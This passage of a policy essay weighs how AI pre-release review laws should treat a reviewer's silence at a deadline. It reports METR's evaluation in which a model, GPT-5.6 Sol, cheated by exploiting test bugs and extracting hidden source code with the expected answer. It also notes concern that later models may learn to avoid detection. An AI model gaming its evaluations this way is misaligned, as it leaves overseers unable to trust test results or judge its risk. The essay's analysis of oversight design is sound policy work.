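Most of the largest developers keep their best models on computers they control and serve customers over the internet, so they can cut off access. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals because officials had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict access to a model.

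A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it. People then keep copies on their own machines, and the developer cannot retrieve them, even if ordered to. Khan notes that the developer also cannot observe what goes wrong. In this respect, publishing weights is much like releasing a modified plant into other people's fields.

The difference between published weights and hosted models is large enough to justify separate defaults. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a sound model costs $100 million and wrongly releasing a dangerous one does $10 billion of harm. Under the rule for unanswered files, silence should count as approval for published weights only if a full review would refuse fewer than one model in 101. If the developer hosts the model and can prevent 90% of the harm by withdrawing it, that threshold rises to one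 in 11.

But a developer can withdraw a model only after someone notices the danger. Officials found the flaw in Fable 5 quickly, but a person using a model to plan a biological attack would not report that it was helping him, and he would keep the instructions after the model went offline. A thief could also copy the weights of a hosted model. A 90% reduction is therefore optimistic for biological attacks, and probably more realistic for a cyberattack that unfolds over weeks.

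Silence about a hosted model should therefore never count as permission to publish its weights later. The 2024 Senate bill expressly counted open-source release as deployment, so that release would be the natural point to require a second answer.

The power to withdraw a hosted model is worth having whether silence means approval or refusal, because reviews miss things. Ho and two colleagues warn that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks" and would add a system for reporting harm after release. Biometric Update quotes their warning in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an article on a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require Energy Department approval before a model goes on the market.

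### When sixty days end without a usable result

A reviewer can also work hard for the whole period and still not know the answer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

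The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
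|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

Suppose a law like Gottheimer's gave the reviewer 30 days and one extension, and a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR applied no such limit, and its evaluation was voluntary. A developer submits a complete file on 1 March, the reviewer extends the period, and on 30 April the reviewer has no better evidence than METR's three figures. The model is below the limit on the first figure and above it on the other two.

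Under tacit approval, the developer can release the model on 1 May with no extra safeguards. The reviewer could try to object on the last day, but the developer would cite the 11.3-hour figure and the standard method. Because the model's cheating has made the test useless, the model can be released. This creates a bad incentive even if nobody at the company planned it.

Tacit refusal prevents the model's release but doesn't tell the developer whether the reviewer mislaid the file, ran out of staff or got three incompatible numbers. If the developer guesses that cheating was the problem, it may train the model to stop cheating in tests. METR isn't sure that would be an improvement. It would worry more about future models that showed far fewer bad habits, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

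A reasoned extension requires the reviewer to tell the developer what went wrong and how it plans to fix it. The reviewer could repair the tasks whose bugs the model exploited and reword the instructions, since METR believes the wording can affect how often models cheat. If the reviewer needs 30 more days, the new deadline is 30 May, and the developer can help by sharing its own test results. The extension is worth granting because the work is specific and could change the answer.

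A month might not be enough, though. The reviewer can fix a bug in that time but would struggle to write and check a new set of tasks that take people hundreds of hours. If the second attempt also fails, the reviewer will have to judge the risk from other evidence.

METR did this. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research or meet the critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety rules. A reader may doubt this judgement, which relies partly on the developer's figures, but METR still gave an answer, and an inconclusive test amounts to silence only if the reviewer says nothing about it.

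A neglected application differs from one with an inconclusive test result because nobody has run the tests, so the file contains no evidence either way. The reviewer's only reason for an extension is a backlog, which would not be a valid ground under Article 13 of the Services Directive. More time might not help if the same three people still had the same queue. The developer needs a court order or a better-funded reviewer, whereas after an inconclusive test, a court order to decide at once would only force the reviewer to guess.

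A model whose review was neglected is probably no more dangerous than the others in the queue, but one that breaks the test may be unusually capable or devious, so it deserves more suspicion than average. A law could separate the two cases by making the reviewer keep a dated record of its tests and give it to the developer on the last day. If the record is empty, the developer should get a quick hearing and perhaps its fee back. If it shows serious work, the reviewer should get its extension.

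It isn't obvious which side of this line Gottheimer's bill would put the example on. The government might claim that it completed its review by reporting that it could not tell. The developer would reply that it may release the model because a review with three incompatible results is unfinished.

### Designs between the two defaults

Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of an automatic green light. This is a good idea, but the law would still need a rule for what happens when the extension ends. For example, Gottheimer's bill already allows a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, and then lets the developer release the model. Gottheimer told a public event that it was very important to look at these models before developers deploy them, but his bill guarantees this only if the NSA finishes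 its review on time.

A law could treat the reviewer's silence as approval to release a finished model to trusted partners but not to the public. Under the executive order, the government already helps choose trusted partners who get a covered model early. Banks and hospitals could start looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems, and the developer would earn some money while waiting for the late review. The partners' competitors would be right to complain, as would small firms that officials overlooked. The approach also works only for hosted models, because a partner with a copy of the weights could leak them.

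A duty to publish the reviewer's position would help in all these cases and add little burden. By the deadline, the reviewer would have to announce that it had no objection, that it objected and why, or that it could not tell, so the public would know whether anyone had looked. Present practice falls well short of this. A confidentiality agreement required METR to get approval for its post from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR reports that its conclusions did not change and that it understood the review to concern confidential information, but it warns that OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions based on non-public material. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials have reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

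Some details should stay secret, since a full account of how a model found a weakness would help others exploit that weakness. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect confidential information, including national security information, but would otherwise generally leave them free to publish. The reviewer could likewise publish its conclusion and send the dangerous details only to the developer.

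Fast court review addresses the fear that a regulator will delay endlessly or out of spite. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which a rule about release would miss.

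These time limits protect developers well, but they let the government's silence end the restriction. If an official forgets to renew the order on day 90, the model becomes available again even if it is dangerous. The Secretary also has to show an imminent catastrophe before acting, but on 30 April the reviewer in the example can show only that it doesn't know.

The draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress in autumn 2026 has the same difficulty. A company spokesperson describes it in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* as giving the federal government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. A test that came out at 11.3,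 71 or over 270 hours would persuade few judges of that.

Anthropic's June framework contained a better tool for this case. One of its options for legislators would let an agency act if the independent evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to assess the model properly. The agency would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. Remedies could include fines for releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks and a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. This gives the developer a reason to submit early and open its systems, whereas OpenAI's deadline gives it a reason to wait for time to run out. Penalizing the developer would be unfair if the evaluator had simply been slow, so the dated record of tests would be needed here too.

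The last design keeps tacit approval for models below the capability threshold. Any harm would then come mostly from a badly set threshold, which the legislature can correct. The reviewer would also have fewer models to examine.

| Design | If the period ends without an answer | Who bears the delay | Who bears the harm from a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit approval | Public release | Nobody after the deadline | The public |
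| Tacit refusal | No release | The developer and its customers, with no fixed end | Mostly nobody, unless the model escapes or a thief copies it |
| One reasoned extension | A further fixed wait, then another default | The developer and its customers, for that period | Depends on the final default |
| Limited release | Trusted partners only | Other customers and the partners' competitors | The partners first, then the public if the model leaks |
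| Duty to publish a position | Depends on the default it accompanies | Same as under that default | The same people, but with some warning |
| Fast court review | A judge decides what happens next | The developer, until the ruling | The public, if the judge wrongly allows release |
| Tacit approval below a threshold | Release of less capable models only | Developers above the threshold | The public, if the threshold misses a dangerous model |

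Several of these could be combined. For a hosted model above the threshold, the reviewer could have 30 days to answer and could extend that once, giving reasons. If the reviewer had still not answered by then, the developer could release the model to trusted partners and would get a hearing within, say, two weeks. Public release would need an express answer from the reviewer or the court. Publishing the weights would also need one, even if the public could already use the hosted version. An uncertain answer, such as METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol, would be enough, provided that the law gave the reviewer the right to publish it.

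The developer of a sound model would still lose some weeks of sales because the review was late. Compensating it would be fairer than making strangers carry the risk, but the sums could be very large for a reviewer with $100 million a year, and a reviewer that feared the bill might approve models to avoid it. The Treasury would therefore have to pay, which would give the government a reason to fund the reviews properly.
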